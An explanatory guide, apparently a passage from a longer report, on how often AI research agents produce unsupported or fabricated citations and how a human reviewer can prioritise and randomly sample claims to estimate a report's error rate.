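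The same company's model can also behave differently in a consumer product than in the programming interface that researchers often use. *Sources of Truth* (2026) sent 1,140 prompts about mental health through both routes. The products averaged 14.0 citations per response and the interfaces 9.4. Most of the difference came from GPT-5.4 mini, which searched the web for only half of its requests. It cited 21 different English-language websites in total, compared with 641 for ChatGPT. An audit through the programming interface may therefore be a poor guide to a report generated in the app.

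### Whether more citations mean lower accuracy

Onweller and colleagues argue that there is a trade-off between how many citations a model produces and how accurate they are. OpenAI's models produced the most citations in their test but scored only 39% to 59% for support, while the best Claude model reached 77%. The researchers suggest that a model drawing on many passages is more likely to mix up facts from different sources.

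Comparisons between other systems show no consistent relationship between the number of citations and their reliability. In Fan and colleagues' results, the two agents with the most citations also had the highest rates of full support. In *DeepTRACE*, GPT-5's deep research mode gave about 200 citations per answer and had the highest accuracy, at 79%, while You.com's ARI agent gave about 66 and was 39% accurate. Fabricated links seem more common in deep research agents than in ordinary search models, at 10.7% against 4.8%, but Google's agent supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent gave 41 links per question and fabricated a smaller share than most of the search models did.

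Singha Roy and colleagues found that systems citing more documents tended to overstate more (correlation 0.37). Within each system, however, reports that cited more documents were hardly worse than the rest (correlation 0.03). The within-system comparison is more informative because it holds the model constant, and it suggests that other differences between the systems account for most of the pattern.

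#### The search-depth experiment

The best evidence for a trade-off is an experiment in which Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that an agent could make. They did this for two models and measured the share of citations that supported their claims:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
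| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, while more than 92% of links still worked and led to pages on the right topic. Differences between models can't explain these drops, since each column describes a single model. More than half of GPT-5.4's drop occurred between 2 and 10 calls, while Claude Opus 4.6 declined slowly and then levelled off at about 50.

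Several other explanations are possible. The researchers don't give the number of citations at each depth, and the starting percentages in the top row could come from as few as 14 citations for GPT-5.4 and five for Claude Opus 4.6. Extra searching may also change what an agent writes. A report based on two searches might repeat simple facts from two pages, while one based on 150 might combine many sources in each paragraph. More sentences would then fail under the researchers' rule for citations at the end of a passage and their separate judgement of each source, even if the agent had read everything correctly.

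GPT-5.4's results in the depth experiment are also hard to reconcile with the main benchmark. It scored 48% in the benchmark, where the commercial models made 73 to 211 tool calls, but only 17% to 37% in the depth experiment with limits of 70 calls or more. Claude Opus 4.6 was more consistent, scoring 54% in the benchmark and 58% to 62% at those limits.

The experiment gives a reason to be wary of very long searches, but it doesn't show that a report with 200 citations has a higher error rate than one with 50. The report with 200 citations will usually have more errors in total, though. If 20% of citations fail in both reports, a reviewer would expect 40 bad citations in the longer one and ten in the shorter one.

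### Where in the agent the errors arise

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* traces citation errors through three open-source systems that split the work among several agents. For each faulty sentence in the final report, the software compares the last agent's output with its input. If the input already contained the sentence with the same citations, the software moves back to the agent that supplied it. The test covered 20 questions from *DeepResearch Bench*.

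| System | Sentences with adequate citations | Errors from the lead agent | Errors from other agents | Errors that were invented material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 85% | 15% | 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 53% | 47% | 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 0% | 95% |

In all three systems, the lead agent, which assembles the final report, caused most of the errors. In AI-Q and MS-Agent, its errors were mostly lost or omitted citations for information it had. In TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, the lead agent often invented precise statistics and attributed them to sources.

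These figures probably overstate the lead agent's share of the mistakes. The tracing works backwards and stops at the first agent found to have made a mistake, so if a research agent invents a fact and the lead agent then drops its citation, only the lead agent is blamed. When the researchers tested each agent separately, AI-Q's research agents made mistakes in 71% of sampled sentences, compared with 31% for its lead agent. The method is also imperfect, matching people's labels for the type of error, or no error, on 76% of 50 sentences.

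Summarising one document caused far fewer errors than combining several. MS-Agent's summaries of individual pages had mistakes in 1% of sampled sentences, while AI-Q's summaries of all the pages from one search had mistakes in 62%. The researchers therefore tried giving AI-Q's lead agent the original snippets instead of the research agents' notes. In a separate test, they told it not to use information without a citation. Each change raised the share of adequately cited sentences from about 65% to 70% on 50 questions. With standard errors of three to four points, the true improvement could be small.

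Agents can also go wrong by not reading their sources. Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. Luna otherwise worked from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. The researchers then gave both models the full text of the documents and told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of materially overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Providing only the documents or only the instructions reduced overstatement far less.

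When a citation fails in a report from a system like AI-Q, it is worth looking for a better source before deleting the claim, because more than two thirds of the errors involve information that was available to the agent. If the report comes from a system like TrajectoryKit, a claim with a failed citation is probably invented.

### Citation errors in human-written articles

People also cite sources that don't support their claims. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) combined 46 studies that compared statements in medical journal articles with the works they cited. About 17% of the citations were inaccurate, and about 8% had major errors. Their 2015 review found rates of 25% and 12%.

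These rates are not directly comparable with the 23% to 61% failure rates that Onweller and colleagues found for commercial models, because people checked the citations in the medical studies and an LLM judge checked those in the AI reports. The closest comparison is the hand-labelled sample in *DEER*, where 6% of readable claims lacked support. That is similar to the human rate for major errors, but it comes from one small sample, and the subjects and definitions differ.

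Dead links are common in human writing too. Rao and colleagues report that when researchers tested the web addresses in the Harvard Law Review in 2014, more than 70% no longer worked. Those links had years to decay, so a dead link in a report that an agent has just finished is much more suspicious.

### A first estimate for the running example

A reviewer who knows nothing else about the invented report could start by assuming that 10% to 30% of its 160 cited claims, or 16 to 48, lack full support. This range is a judgement based on the hand-labelled sample and the better results for 2025 systems. It should be higher if the report came from a small model or consists mainly of broad conclusions, and it doesn't cover the 40 uncited claims. Once the reviewer has checked some of the report's claims, those results are a better guide than any published average.

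## Choosing which claims to check first

A reviewer can check 40 to 50 of the hypothetical report's 200 claims in four hours. Checking them in page order would use most of that time on the introduction and background. The reviewer can instead triage the claims by deciding which to check first, which to sample and which to leave unchecked.

### A ranking rule

Let p be the chance that a claim is wrong and L the loss if the error stands. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. A check that finds the error with probability d lowers it to p × L × (1 − d), so the check avoids a loss of p × L × d. The reviewer will run out of minutes before running out of claims, so the first checks should be those that avoid the most loss per minute:

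priority = (chance the claim is wrong × loss if the error stands × chance the check finds it) ÷ minutes needed

The reviewer can express the loss in money or on a scale from 0 to 100, since only the comparison between claims matters. The rule assumes that someone corrects every error the reviewer finds.

Suppose the invented report advises a city to replace its diesel buses with electric ones. Three of its claims might score as follows:

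| Claim | Chance wrong | Loss | Chance found | Minutes | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime cost of an electric bus, with a citation | 0.10 | 100 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.90 |
| "Cities that switched have saved money", an uncited synthesis | 0.30 | 100 | 0.50 | 60 | 0.25 |
| Year the national subsidy scheme opened, given as background | 0.05 | 2 | 0.95 | 2 | 0.05 |

The synthesis is three times as likely to be wrong as the cost figure, and checking it avoids more loss, 15 points against 9. But checking it takes an hour, and in that time the reviewer could check six claims like the cost figure and avoid 54 points.

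All of these inputs are guesses, and modest changes can reorder the list:

| Change | New priority | Order of checking |
|---|---|---|
| The cost figure has a 2% chance of being wrong | 0.18 | Synthesis, cost, date |
| A table of the cities cuts the synthesis check to 15 minutes | 1.00 | Synthesis, cost, date |
| The reviewer gives the synthesis a 10-minute look that finds 20% of errors | 0.60 | Cost, synthesis, date |
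| The city's right to the subsidy depends on the date, so the loss is 40 | 0.95 | Date, cost, synthesis |

In the original table, the cost figure scores 3.6 times as high as the synthesis and 19 times as high as the date. A guess that is off by a factor of four could swap the first two claims but would leave the date last. Rough guesses are good enough to set aside the trivial claims, which is most of the work. Making four estimates for each of 200 claims would use up much of the budget, so it makes sense to score only the serious candidates. Scores also change during checking, because once a page is open, other claims that cite it take less time to check and move up the list.

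In *PA-User*, Zerhoudi (2026) simulated readers who follow a similar rule, accepting, checking or discarding each search result depending on the stakes, their trust in that kind of source and their remaining effort. These readers checked 34.5% of results, compared with 70.2% for simulated readers with unlimited effort, and did four percentage points worse on a measure of bad decisions. Zerhoudi chose the error rates and the odds of catching a mistake, so the simulation can't show whether real readers would do as well. Discarding is still a useful option for reports, because deleting a doubtful claim that adds nothing to the argument takes less work than checking it.

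### Finding the key claims

A key claim is one that, if false, would change the report's conclusion or a decision based on it. The quickest way to find key claims is to work back from the conclusion. The reviewer writes the recommendation in one sentence, asks what must be true for it to hold, and finds those claims in the report. The reviewer then asks the same question about each of those claims, until reaching claims that rest directly on a source or have no support.

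For the bus report, the sentence might be "The city should switch because electric buses cost less over their lifetime." That depends on the purchase price, the energy cost per kilometre, the maintenance cost and the battery life. Suppose the report also uses the energy cost to calculate the annual saving per bus, the payback period and the fleet's total saving. If the energy cost is wrong, all four claims are wrong, even though they agree with one another. Its loss in the ranking rule should therefore include the loss from errors in the other three. The most prominent number isn't always the best one to check, since the energy cost may well appear only in a footnote while the total saving is in the summary.

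It also helps to ask how wrong a claim would have to be to change the decision. If electric buses come out €100,000 cheaper, a €5,000 error in the purchase price doesn't change the choice. *Fact-checking what matters* (Cunliffe-Jones, 2026) makes a similar distinction for news. A report of an air crash may name the wrong type of plane and still give readers an accurate understanding of what happened, but a report that names the wrong winner of an election does not.

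### Signs that a claim may be wrong

The chance that a claim is wrong is the hardest input to estimate. Evidence supports some signs of error, but most of it comes from small or specialised studies.

Disagreement between models is one of the better signs that a claim is wrong. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a language model checked claims in AI answers against European heart-treatment guidelines. A second, stronger model reviewed 300 claims that the first had accepted, and disputed 11. Without seeing either model's verdict, a clinical expert found that three of the 11 disputed claims were wrong (27%), compared with two of 89 randomly chosen undisputed ones (2%). With so few disputed claims, their true error rate could be from about 10% to 57%, but even 10% is well above 2%.

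Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, found a similar pattern when ten models supplied academic references from memory. Only 16.5% of the titles given by only one model matched a real publication in the databases, compared with 87.4% of those given by two models and 95.6% of those given by three or more. Models tend to invent different references, but several can recall the same real publication. Agreement is less reassuring for claims based on web searches, because several agents can read the same mistaken page.

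Claims that synthesize several sources also deserve suspicion. As the previous section described, even the best system Singha Roy and colleagues tested materially overstated about a quarter of its main conclusions. People who check reports by hand also find overstated claims. In *DealsFlow* (2026), two reviewers rated 240 cited claims in 20 AI-written reports on start-ups seeking investment and found 84.2% fully supported. Of the 29 corrections the reports needed, 12 toned down overstated or partly supported claims, eight removed or replaced unsupported ones, and only three repaired citations. The other six added important matters the reports had left out, which reviewers could not have found by checking existing claims alone.

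Error rates also depend on the field, but a broad label such as "medicine" is only a rough guide. In Naser's test, the share of references that failed to match a publication ranged from 26.6% in language technology and AI to 50.1% in structural engineering. All ten models also did worse when Naser asked for recent work instead of classics. A likely reason is that the models had seen less text about recent papers and about engineering. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that the rate of dead links differed by 17.1 percentage points between the best and worst subfields of medicine, nearly three times the gap between whole fields. A reviewer might therefore raise the estimated chance of error for recent or obscure topics within a report, rather than for everything in one discipline.

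The cardiology study doesn't show that numbers are more likely to be wrong than other claims. Wrong numerical thresholds made up 25 of the 59 distinct errors that the expert confirmed, but heart guidelines contain many thresholds, and the study doesn't give an error rate for numbers. *DataSTORM* (2026) describes a system that writes reports from databases. When one of its developers checked 50 numerical claims, 43 matched the cited results, five did not and two were unclear.

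When numbers are wrong, they are typically misattributed. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labelled 256 numerical claims in papers by AI agents that had run their own experiments. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A check that only searched the files for each number would have passed 87% to 95% of these misattributed figures. Numbers still often belong near the top of the list, because conclusions depend on them and a reviewer can quickly compare them with a source.

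A missing citation is a reason for concern, but little direct evidence shows how much it raises the chance of error, so the 30% in the example above is a guess. Uncited claims also take longer to check, which lowers their priority unless an error would cause a large loss.

Other plausible signs are less useful. Claim length doesn't help in choosing between claims in one report, because Singha Roy and colleagues found almost no relationship between length and overstatement within a single system (correlation 0.02), although systems that write longer claims do overstate more. The appearance of a reference helps only slightly. Naser found that fabricated references had fewer authors and rarely included "et al.", but the best single feature, the publication year, would pick out the fabricated one from a real and a fabricated reference only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A program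 that combined 27 features reached 88%, which is useful for screening but hard to match by eye.

### How *DeepFact* selected claims

For *DeepFact*, Huang and colleagues had to choose about 40 claims from each report for experts to check. They rated every claim for importance and set a quota for each level. These are the quotas they give as an example, applied to 40 claims:

| Importance | Effect of removing the claim | Quota | Claims |
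|---|---|---|---|
| 5: backbone | Breaks the main argument | 40% | 16 |
| 4: critical support | Weakens it substantially | 35% | 14 |
| 3: standard support | Weakens it moderately | 20% | 8 |
| 2: minor context | Has little or no effect | 5% | 2 |
| 1: irrelevant | Improves the report's focus | 0% | 0 |

If a report has too few claims at one level, the spare places go to the other levels. Within each level, the researchers draw claims at random but give extra weight to those an AI checker has marked as unsupported or uncertain. They call this weight ρ and do not specify its value. If ρ is 3 and the checker has marked five of the 20 claims at one level, the total weight is 5 × 3 + 15 × 1 = 30, so each marked claim has a 10% chance of being drawn first and each of the others 3.3%.

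The procedure uses a claim's importance to estimate the loss from an error, and the AI checker's verdict to estimate the chance of one. It ignores how long each check will take, which makes sense for researchers who want hard cases but not for a reviewer with four hours. Its random element is worth copying, because the AI checker was right on only 69% of claims when Huang and colleagues later tested it. Ranking claims strictly by its verdicts would have left many errors at the bottom of the list.

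A reviewer can use the importance scale without the software, but needs to adjust it for how the reader will use the report. The scale measures how much a claim matters to the report's argument, and the reader may want the report for something else. If the city's finance director plans to copy one table of bus prices into a budget, every price in that table is a key claim, even if it plays a minor role in the text.

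### Research on check-worthiness

Researchers who build tools for journalists call a claim check-worthy if it is factual and merits a fact-checker's time. *MedFact* (2025) applies this idea to medical answers from AI systems, using four criteria: how widely people are discussing the claim, whether the public wants to know the answer, whether the answer would influence decisions, and whether the claim relates to current events. For a reviewer checking a single report, only the influence on decisions matters much. For example, the lifetime cost of a bus may not interest the general public but may still decide a report's recommendation.

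Labelling each claim as worth checking or not also does little to shorten the list. *DeepFact* describes an earlier collection of AI answers, Factcheck-Bench, whose creators labelled 661 of 678 claims as check-worthy. Software can't easily learn which claims matter from fact-checkers' past choices either. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) points out that fact-checkers leave many worthwhile claims unchecked for lack of time, so an unchecked claim isn't necessarily unimportant.

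A well-chosen claim may still be impossible to settle, because, as *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* (2024) notes, there may be no evidence for or against it. The ranking rule places such claims lower because a check is less likely to find an error in them. For example, a forecast in a confidential company plan might matter a great deal, but if the reviewer can't obtain the plan, the time is better spent on other claims. The reviewer should still tell the reader that the forecast is unchecked.

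### How professional fact-checkers choose

Sehat, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Misinformation as a Harm*, interviewed 23 professional fact-checkers from 15 countries. The overwhelming majority said they could not check everything they thought important. All gave priority to claims that could cause physical harm, such as false health advice or rumours that provoke attacks. They also considered how far a claim was likely to spread and whether a published correction would make a difference. Most had no fixed procedure and relied on their own judgement and discussions with colleagues.

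Fact-checkers at the British charity Full Fact choose claims in a morning discussion, according to *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (2023). An editor at a news organisation in the same study looked at a claim's spread, severity and amplification. Full Fact (2025) says it weighs how prominent a claim is, how often people repeat it and how much harm it could do. It has seen well over 50 instances of people confusing the number of patients on NHS waiting lists with the number of cases, and each new correction takes little work because it has already done the research.

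Of the factors in the ranking rule, fact-checkers give most weight to the loss and some to the minutes. After comparing 250 false or misleading claims, Cunliffe-Jones developed a model intended to make their judgement of harm more systematic. Fact-checkers using it ask whether a claim creates a substantially false understanding, whether enough people believe it to cause a particular harm, and whether those people are able and motivated to act on it. Organisations in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have tried the model since 2024, but independent researchers have not yet compared its predictions with what happened. The model's last question is also useful for checking a report, where it becomes whether anyone will do something differently because of the claim.

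News fact-checkers have an easier task in one respect, because they vouch only for the claims they choose to check. An editor or manager who approves a report takes responsibility for all of it, including the claims nobody checked.

### Whether to check every reference

In *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research*, Gogovi (2026) argues that students must verify every reference a general-purpose chatbot gives from memory, because 30% to 50% of them may have wrong details. When a tool extracts information from papers supplied to it, Gogovi considers it enough to check 25%, spread across different kinds of material. Gogovi doesn't test either recommendation, but the ranking rule also supports checking almost every reference from memory if errors are common and each check takes seconds.

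A reviewer should normally confirm that every cited page exists and is on the right topic. This might take 30 seconds per source, or half an hour for the invented report's 60 sources. Confirming that the sources support all 160 cited claims would take more than 12 hours at six minutes per claim, even after allowing for shared sources.

Checking every claim is still right when any single error could do serious harm, as in a table of drug doses. It is also right for reference works, because nobody can predict which entry a reader will rely on. If there isn't enough time to do this, the solution is to find more time or shorten the report.

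For most other reports, spreading the time evenly protects the reader less well than concentrating on the key claims. Suppose 20 of the invented report's 200 claims are key. An error in one of them causes a loss of 100 points, and an error in any of the other 180 causes a loss of 2. If every claim has a 10% chance of being wrong, the expected loss without checking is 236 points. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each key claim and finds 90% of the errors among them avoids 180 points of that loss in 200 minutes. Spreading the four hours over all 200 claims would leave 72 seconds for each, and the reviewer would have to find 76% of the errors to do as well.

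### Why part of the budget needs a random sample

Targeted checks are good at finding errors, but they can't show how many remain. If a reviewer picks 20 suspicious claims and finds six errors, the error rate among the other 180 could be 3% or 20%. Finding no errors among 20 well-sourced key claims wouldn't reveal the error rate among the rest either. In *DeepFact*, 27% of the test claims were unsupported, not counting errors that the researchers planted, but the way they chose the claims makes this figure a poor guide to whole reports. Published fact-checks have the same limitation because, as *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) explains, fact-checkers do not work from a random sample of public claims.

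The cardiology study shows how many errors can escape a targeted search. Its software flagged 606 claims, and a check of those found 284 real errors. To find out what the software had missed, the researchers gave the expert the 100 accepted claims described above, of which five were wrong. Simply reporting 5% would have been misleading, because the sample included all 11 disputed claims, which made up 11% of the sample but only 3.7% of the 300 claims it came from. The researchers therefore weighted the two groups by their true shares:

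(289 ÷ 300) × (2 ÷ 89) + (11 ÷ 300) × (3 ÷ 11) = 3.2%

At that rate, the 14,274 accepted claims would contain about 452 undetected errors, more than the 284 the software caught. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 95 to 963, but it could not have been made without the randomly chosen claims.

A reviewer should therefore set aside some time to check claims drawn at random, and keep those results separate from the targeted checks. In the bus example, checking the 20 key claims leaves 40 minutes, enough for only six or seven random claims at six minutes each. A reader who needs to know the error rate of the whole report will have to do fewer targeted checks or allow more time.

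## Checking a random sample and reading the result

In the bus example, the reviewer had time for only about six random checks among the 180 claims that weren't key. Even if all six claims were right, as many as 69 of the 180 could still be wrong. Most of the calculations below therefore assume that the reviewer spends all four hours on random checks, which is enough time for 40 claims.

To draw the sample, the reviewer numbers the claims from 1 to 200 and has a spreadsheet pick 40 different numbers at random. The arithmetic only works if every claim has the same chance of selection, and a reviewer choosing by eye may skip long or difficult claims without noticing.

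### The chance of missing every error

Suppose a report has n claims, f of them are wrong, and the reviewer checks b. Write C(n, b) for the number of ways to choose b claims from n. The sample misses every error only if all b claims come from the n − f correct ones, which can happen in C(n − f, b) ways. All samples are equally likely, so:

chance of missing every error = C(n − f, b) ÷ C(n, b)

If a report makes 200 claims, two of them wrong, and a reader checks 40 at random, the first error has a 160 in 200 chance of being among the unchecked claims. If it is, the second has a 159 in 199 chance. Multiplying these gives a 64% chance of missing both errors. With ten errors, the chance of missing them all falls to 10%.

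The last column of the table is explained below.

| Claims checked, out of 200 | Misses 1 error | Misses 2 errors | Misses 5 errors | Misses 10 errors | Most errors compatible with a clean sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 81% | 59% | 34% | 26 |
| 40 | 80% | 64% | 32% | 10% | 12 |
| 60 | 70% | 49% | 16% | 3% | 8 |
| 100 | 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.1% | 4 |

If the reviewer draws each claim at random, the location of the errors doesn't affect the chance of missing them. Ten errors in one paragraph are as easy to miss as ten spread evenly through the report.

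### What a clean sample rules out

A clean sample is a set of checked claims in which the reviewer found no error. The more errors a report contains, the less likely a clean sample becomes. If 12 of 200 claims are wrong, a random sample of 40 will be clean 6.3% of the time. If 13 are wrong, it will be clean just under 5% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, a clean sample of 40 is therefore compatible with anything from no errors to 12, or 6% of the claims.

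If n checks find no errors, the rule of three gives an approximate upper limit of 3 ÷ n on the error rate, with 95% confidence. For 40 checks, that limit is 7.5%, or 15 claims in 200. The rule approximates the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where p is the error rate. The exact solution is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or 7.2% for 40 checks. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* uses this exact formula for medical trials without any adverse events.

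Both figures are higher than 6% because they assume an unlimited number of claims. In a report of 200 claims, the reviewer knows that 40 are right, so any errors must be among the other 160. Applying the rule of three to those 160 gives 7.5% of 160, which is 12. A shortcut is to multiply the number of unchecked claims by three and divide by the number of checked claims. The result is within one of the exact answer in every row of the table.

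A reviewer may be unable to check some claims in the sample, for example because three of the 40 sources are behind a paywall. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on sampling in financial audits, has a sensible rule for such items. The auditor first treats them as wrong. If that wouldn't change the conclusion, the auditor can leave them unchecked. Otherwise, the auditor has to find other evidence.

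The 95% means that a report with 13 or more errors would rarely produce a clean sample. It doesn't mean that this report has a 95% chance of containing 12 errors or fewer. To calculate that chance, the reviewer also needs to estimate how likely the report was to be reliable, based on what was known before the check.

### The predictive value of a pass

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, add that step. Their predictive value of a pass (PVP) is the probability that a report is reliable, given that a partial check found no error. They consider two kinds of report. A reliable one has no errors and always passes. An unreliable one has f errors and passes only if the sample misses them all. If p is the probability that the report is reliable before the check, and q is the chance of missing every error, Bayes' rule gives:

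PVP = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × q)

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 reports with 80 claims each, half the reports have no errors and half have two. A reviewer checks five claims at random in each report. All 500 error-free reports pass, but so do about 439 of those with errors. Only 53% of the reports that pass are error-free, barely more than the 50% in the full set.

The same five checks tell the reviewer much more about a shorter report:

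| Claims in the report | Share checked | Chance of missing both errors | Reports that pass | PVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0.22 | 61% | 0.82 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.55 | 78% | 0.64 |
| 40 | 13% | 0.76 | 88% | 0.57 |
| 80 | 6% | 0.88 | 94% | 0.53 |

Adding true claims around the same two errors therefore makes a report more likely to pass and makes the pass less informative. Bańka and Chudziak call this padding. The proof uses the fact that q is a product of b fractions, one for each check:

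(n − f) ÷ n × (n − f − 1) ÷ (n − 1) × …

Each fraction is the chance that the next claim is correct, given that all the earlier ones were. Adding true claims brings every fraction closer to 1, so q rises. Since q is in the denominator of the PVP formula, PVP falls.

The formula can also give the number of checks needed for a given PVP. With two errors and even odds at the start, a PVP of 0.8 takes five checks for a report with 10 claims and 40 checks for one with 80. A PVP of 0.9 takes seven and 53 checks, respectively. The invented report with 200 claims would need 100 checks for a PVP of 0.8 and 133 for 0.9, or 10 and 13 hours at six minutes per check. The 40 checks in the budget give a PVP of 0.61.

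The PVP required depends on the stakes. If accepting a reliable report gains V and accepting an unreliable one loses L, accepting makes sense when PVP is at least L ÷ (V + L). If the loss is four times the gain, PVP must be at least 0.8.

### What the padding result depends on

Bańka and Chudziak tested the model on claims from FEVEROUS and FEVER, two collections in which each claim already has a label showing whether evidence supports it. They assembled 1,000 artificial reports of each kind for every setting and simulated 20 checks of each report. The results matched the formula closely, which was almost guaranteed because the program drew claims at random and read off the correct labels, as the formula describes. The experiment confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how errors occur in real AI-written reports or how well people find them.

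If "reliable" means having no errors, the definition is very strict, because one wrong date makes a report of 200 claims unreliable. If errors were independent, such a report would have an even chance of containing none only if each claim had a 0.35% chance of being wrong. At 1%, the chance of an error-free report is 13%, and at the error rates in published audits it is practically zero. Under this definition, a PVP that starts from 0.5 is therefore far too optimistic for most long reports.

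A more realistic definition of an acceptable report allows a few errors. Suppose a report is acceptable with 2% of its claims wrong and unacceptable with 10% wrong, and both are equally likely before checking. In the invented report, that means four errors or 20. A random sample of 40 claims would contain no errors for 41% of acceptable reports and 0.9% of unacceptable ones, so finding no errors makes it 98% likely that the report is acceptable. If padding made the report ten times as long, with the same error rates and the same 40 checks, the figure would still be 97%, so padding barely weakens the result under this definition.

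It disappears because the number of errors now grows with the report. Bańka and Chudziak found the same when they made 20% of the claims wrong at every length. PVP fell only from 0.82 to 0.76 between 10 and 80 claims, and by the formula it would never fall below 0.75. Padding has its full effect only when all the added claims are true.

Longer AI-written texts usually contain more errors. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for biographies of different lengths. The share of correct facts was 94.5% at about 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of other subjects, it fell from 98.1% in the shortest versions to 96.9% in the longest. The model wrote from memory, so a deep research agent might behave differently. But the search-depth experiment by Onweller and colleagues, described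 earlier, gives no reason to expect an agent that does more research to add only true claims.

A report could still be padded with true claims if its author added standard background from a reliable textbook, or if an editor had removed most of the errors. The strict definition also makes sense for a short list of key claims, where one error could change the decision.

The model also assumes that the reviewer catches every error in the claims they check. If they caught only three quarters of the errors in the sample, the chance of missing both errors in the invented report would rise from 64% to 72%. A clean sample may also be a reason to doubt the checking. If 10% of the report's claims were wrong, the low end of the earlier estimate for cited claims, fewer than 1 in 100 samples of 40 claims would be clean.

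### Estimating an error rate and ruling out a few errors

The table shows how many random checks a long report needs for each of three purposes. The numbers in the last two columns are enough for a 95% chance of catching at least one error.

| Claims in the report | To estimate an error rate of about 20% to within 10 points | To catch an error if 5% of claims are wrong | To catch an error if two claims are wrong |
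|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 48 | 51 | 155 |
| 400 | 54 | 55 | 311 |
| 1,000 | 58 | 57 | 777 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 58 | 1,553 |

A report ten times as long needs only a few more checks for the first two purposes, just as a poll of 1,000 voters is about as informative in a large country as in a small one. But catching one of two errors requires checking about 78% of the claims, whatever the report's length.

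A reviewer can therefore make a useful estimate of a very long report's error rate in a day's work. To promise that the report contains no serious error, the reviewer would have to check almost all of it or have a way to find the claims where an error would be serious first, as described in the previous section.

### Acceptance sampling

Factories faced this problem long before AI. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, Dodge and Romig (1929) showed how a buyer could decide whether to accept a batch of goods after inspecting only part of it. They developed the method, now called acceptance sampling, for the Bell telephone system. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of bullets for the military. Testing a sample avoids using up every bullet while guarding against failures that could be disastrous in battle.

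An acceptance sampling plan sets the sample size and the number of defects allowed in the sample. If the sample stays within that limit, the buyer accepts the batch. If it doesn't, someone inspects every remaining piece. The plan is meant for deciding what to do with the batch, and NIST stresses that it isn't meant to estimate the batch's quality.

The obvious plan allows no defects, but it isn't always the cheapest. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, compared plans for a batch of 1,000 pieces. Each plan had a 10% chance of accepting a batch in which 3% of the pieces were defective. They then calculated how much inspection each plan would need if only 0.45% were normally defective:

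| Defects allowed | Sample size | Chance of having to inspect everything | Average pieces inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 29% | 340 |
| 1 | 125 | 11% | 220 |
| 2 | 170 | 4% | 205 |
| 3 | 210 | 2% | 223 |

The plan that allows no defects has the smallest sample, but it sends so many good batches for full inspection that it needs the most work overall. Reports have the same problem. In the example above, a check that required all 40 sampled claims to be correct would fail 59% of acceptable reports. Allowing one error would lower that to 18%, but it would raise the share of unacceptable reports that pass from 0.9% to 6%.

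The 1941 tables also show that the required sample size depends little on the batch size when the tolerated defect rate is fixed. If the tolerated rate is 1% and no defects are allowed in the sample, a batch of 500 requires a sample of 180, and a batch of 10,000 requires 230.

The claims in a report differ from one another, and some errors matter more than others, whereas Dodge and Romig assumed that the pieces in a batch were alike and that all defects mattered equally. They also wrote that characteristics vital to how a product works may be unsuitable for sampling and need full inspection, and the equivalent in a report is its key claims.

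### Choosing how to draw the sample

In a simple random sample, every claim is equally likely to be checked. Other sampling designs can give more information for the same effort, but the reviewer has to read their results differently.

#### Separate groups

The reviewer can divide the claims into groups, or strata, and sample each separately. A simple random sample of 40 from the invented report would include only about eight of its 40 uncited claims, too few to learn much about them. The reviewer might instead check 20 cited and 20 uncited claims.

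Suppose two of the 20 cited claims are wrong (10%) and six of the 20 uncited ones (30%). Adding them up gives eight errors in 40, or 20%, but that overstates the rate for the whole report because uncited claims make up half the sample and only a fifth of the report. The correct calculation weights each group by its share of the report:

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%

That is about 28 wrong claims instead of 40. According to the PCAOB, an auditor may also need to check fewer items if they are first divided into groups of similar items.

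#### Sampling by importance

Financial auditors often give large transactions a higher chance of selection because mistakes in them matter more. A reviewer can do the same for important claims. Suppose 40 of the 200 claims get a weight of 5 and the other 160 get a weight of 1, for a total weight of 360. In a sample of 36 drawn in proportion to weight, each important claim has a 50% chance of selection and each minor one has a 10% chance. The sample would include about 20 important claims, compared with about seven in a simple random sample of the same size.

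If the reviewer finds three errors, 8.3% of the sample is wrong. This estimates the share of the report's claims that are wrong, weighted by importance. To estimate the unweighted share, the reviewer counts each error as 1 divided by that claim's chance of selection. Two wrong important claims and one wrong minor claim would give 2 ÷ 0.5 + 1 ÷ 0.1 = 14 wrong claims, or 7% of the report's claims.

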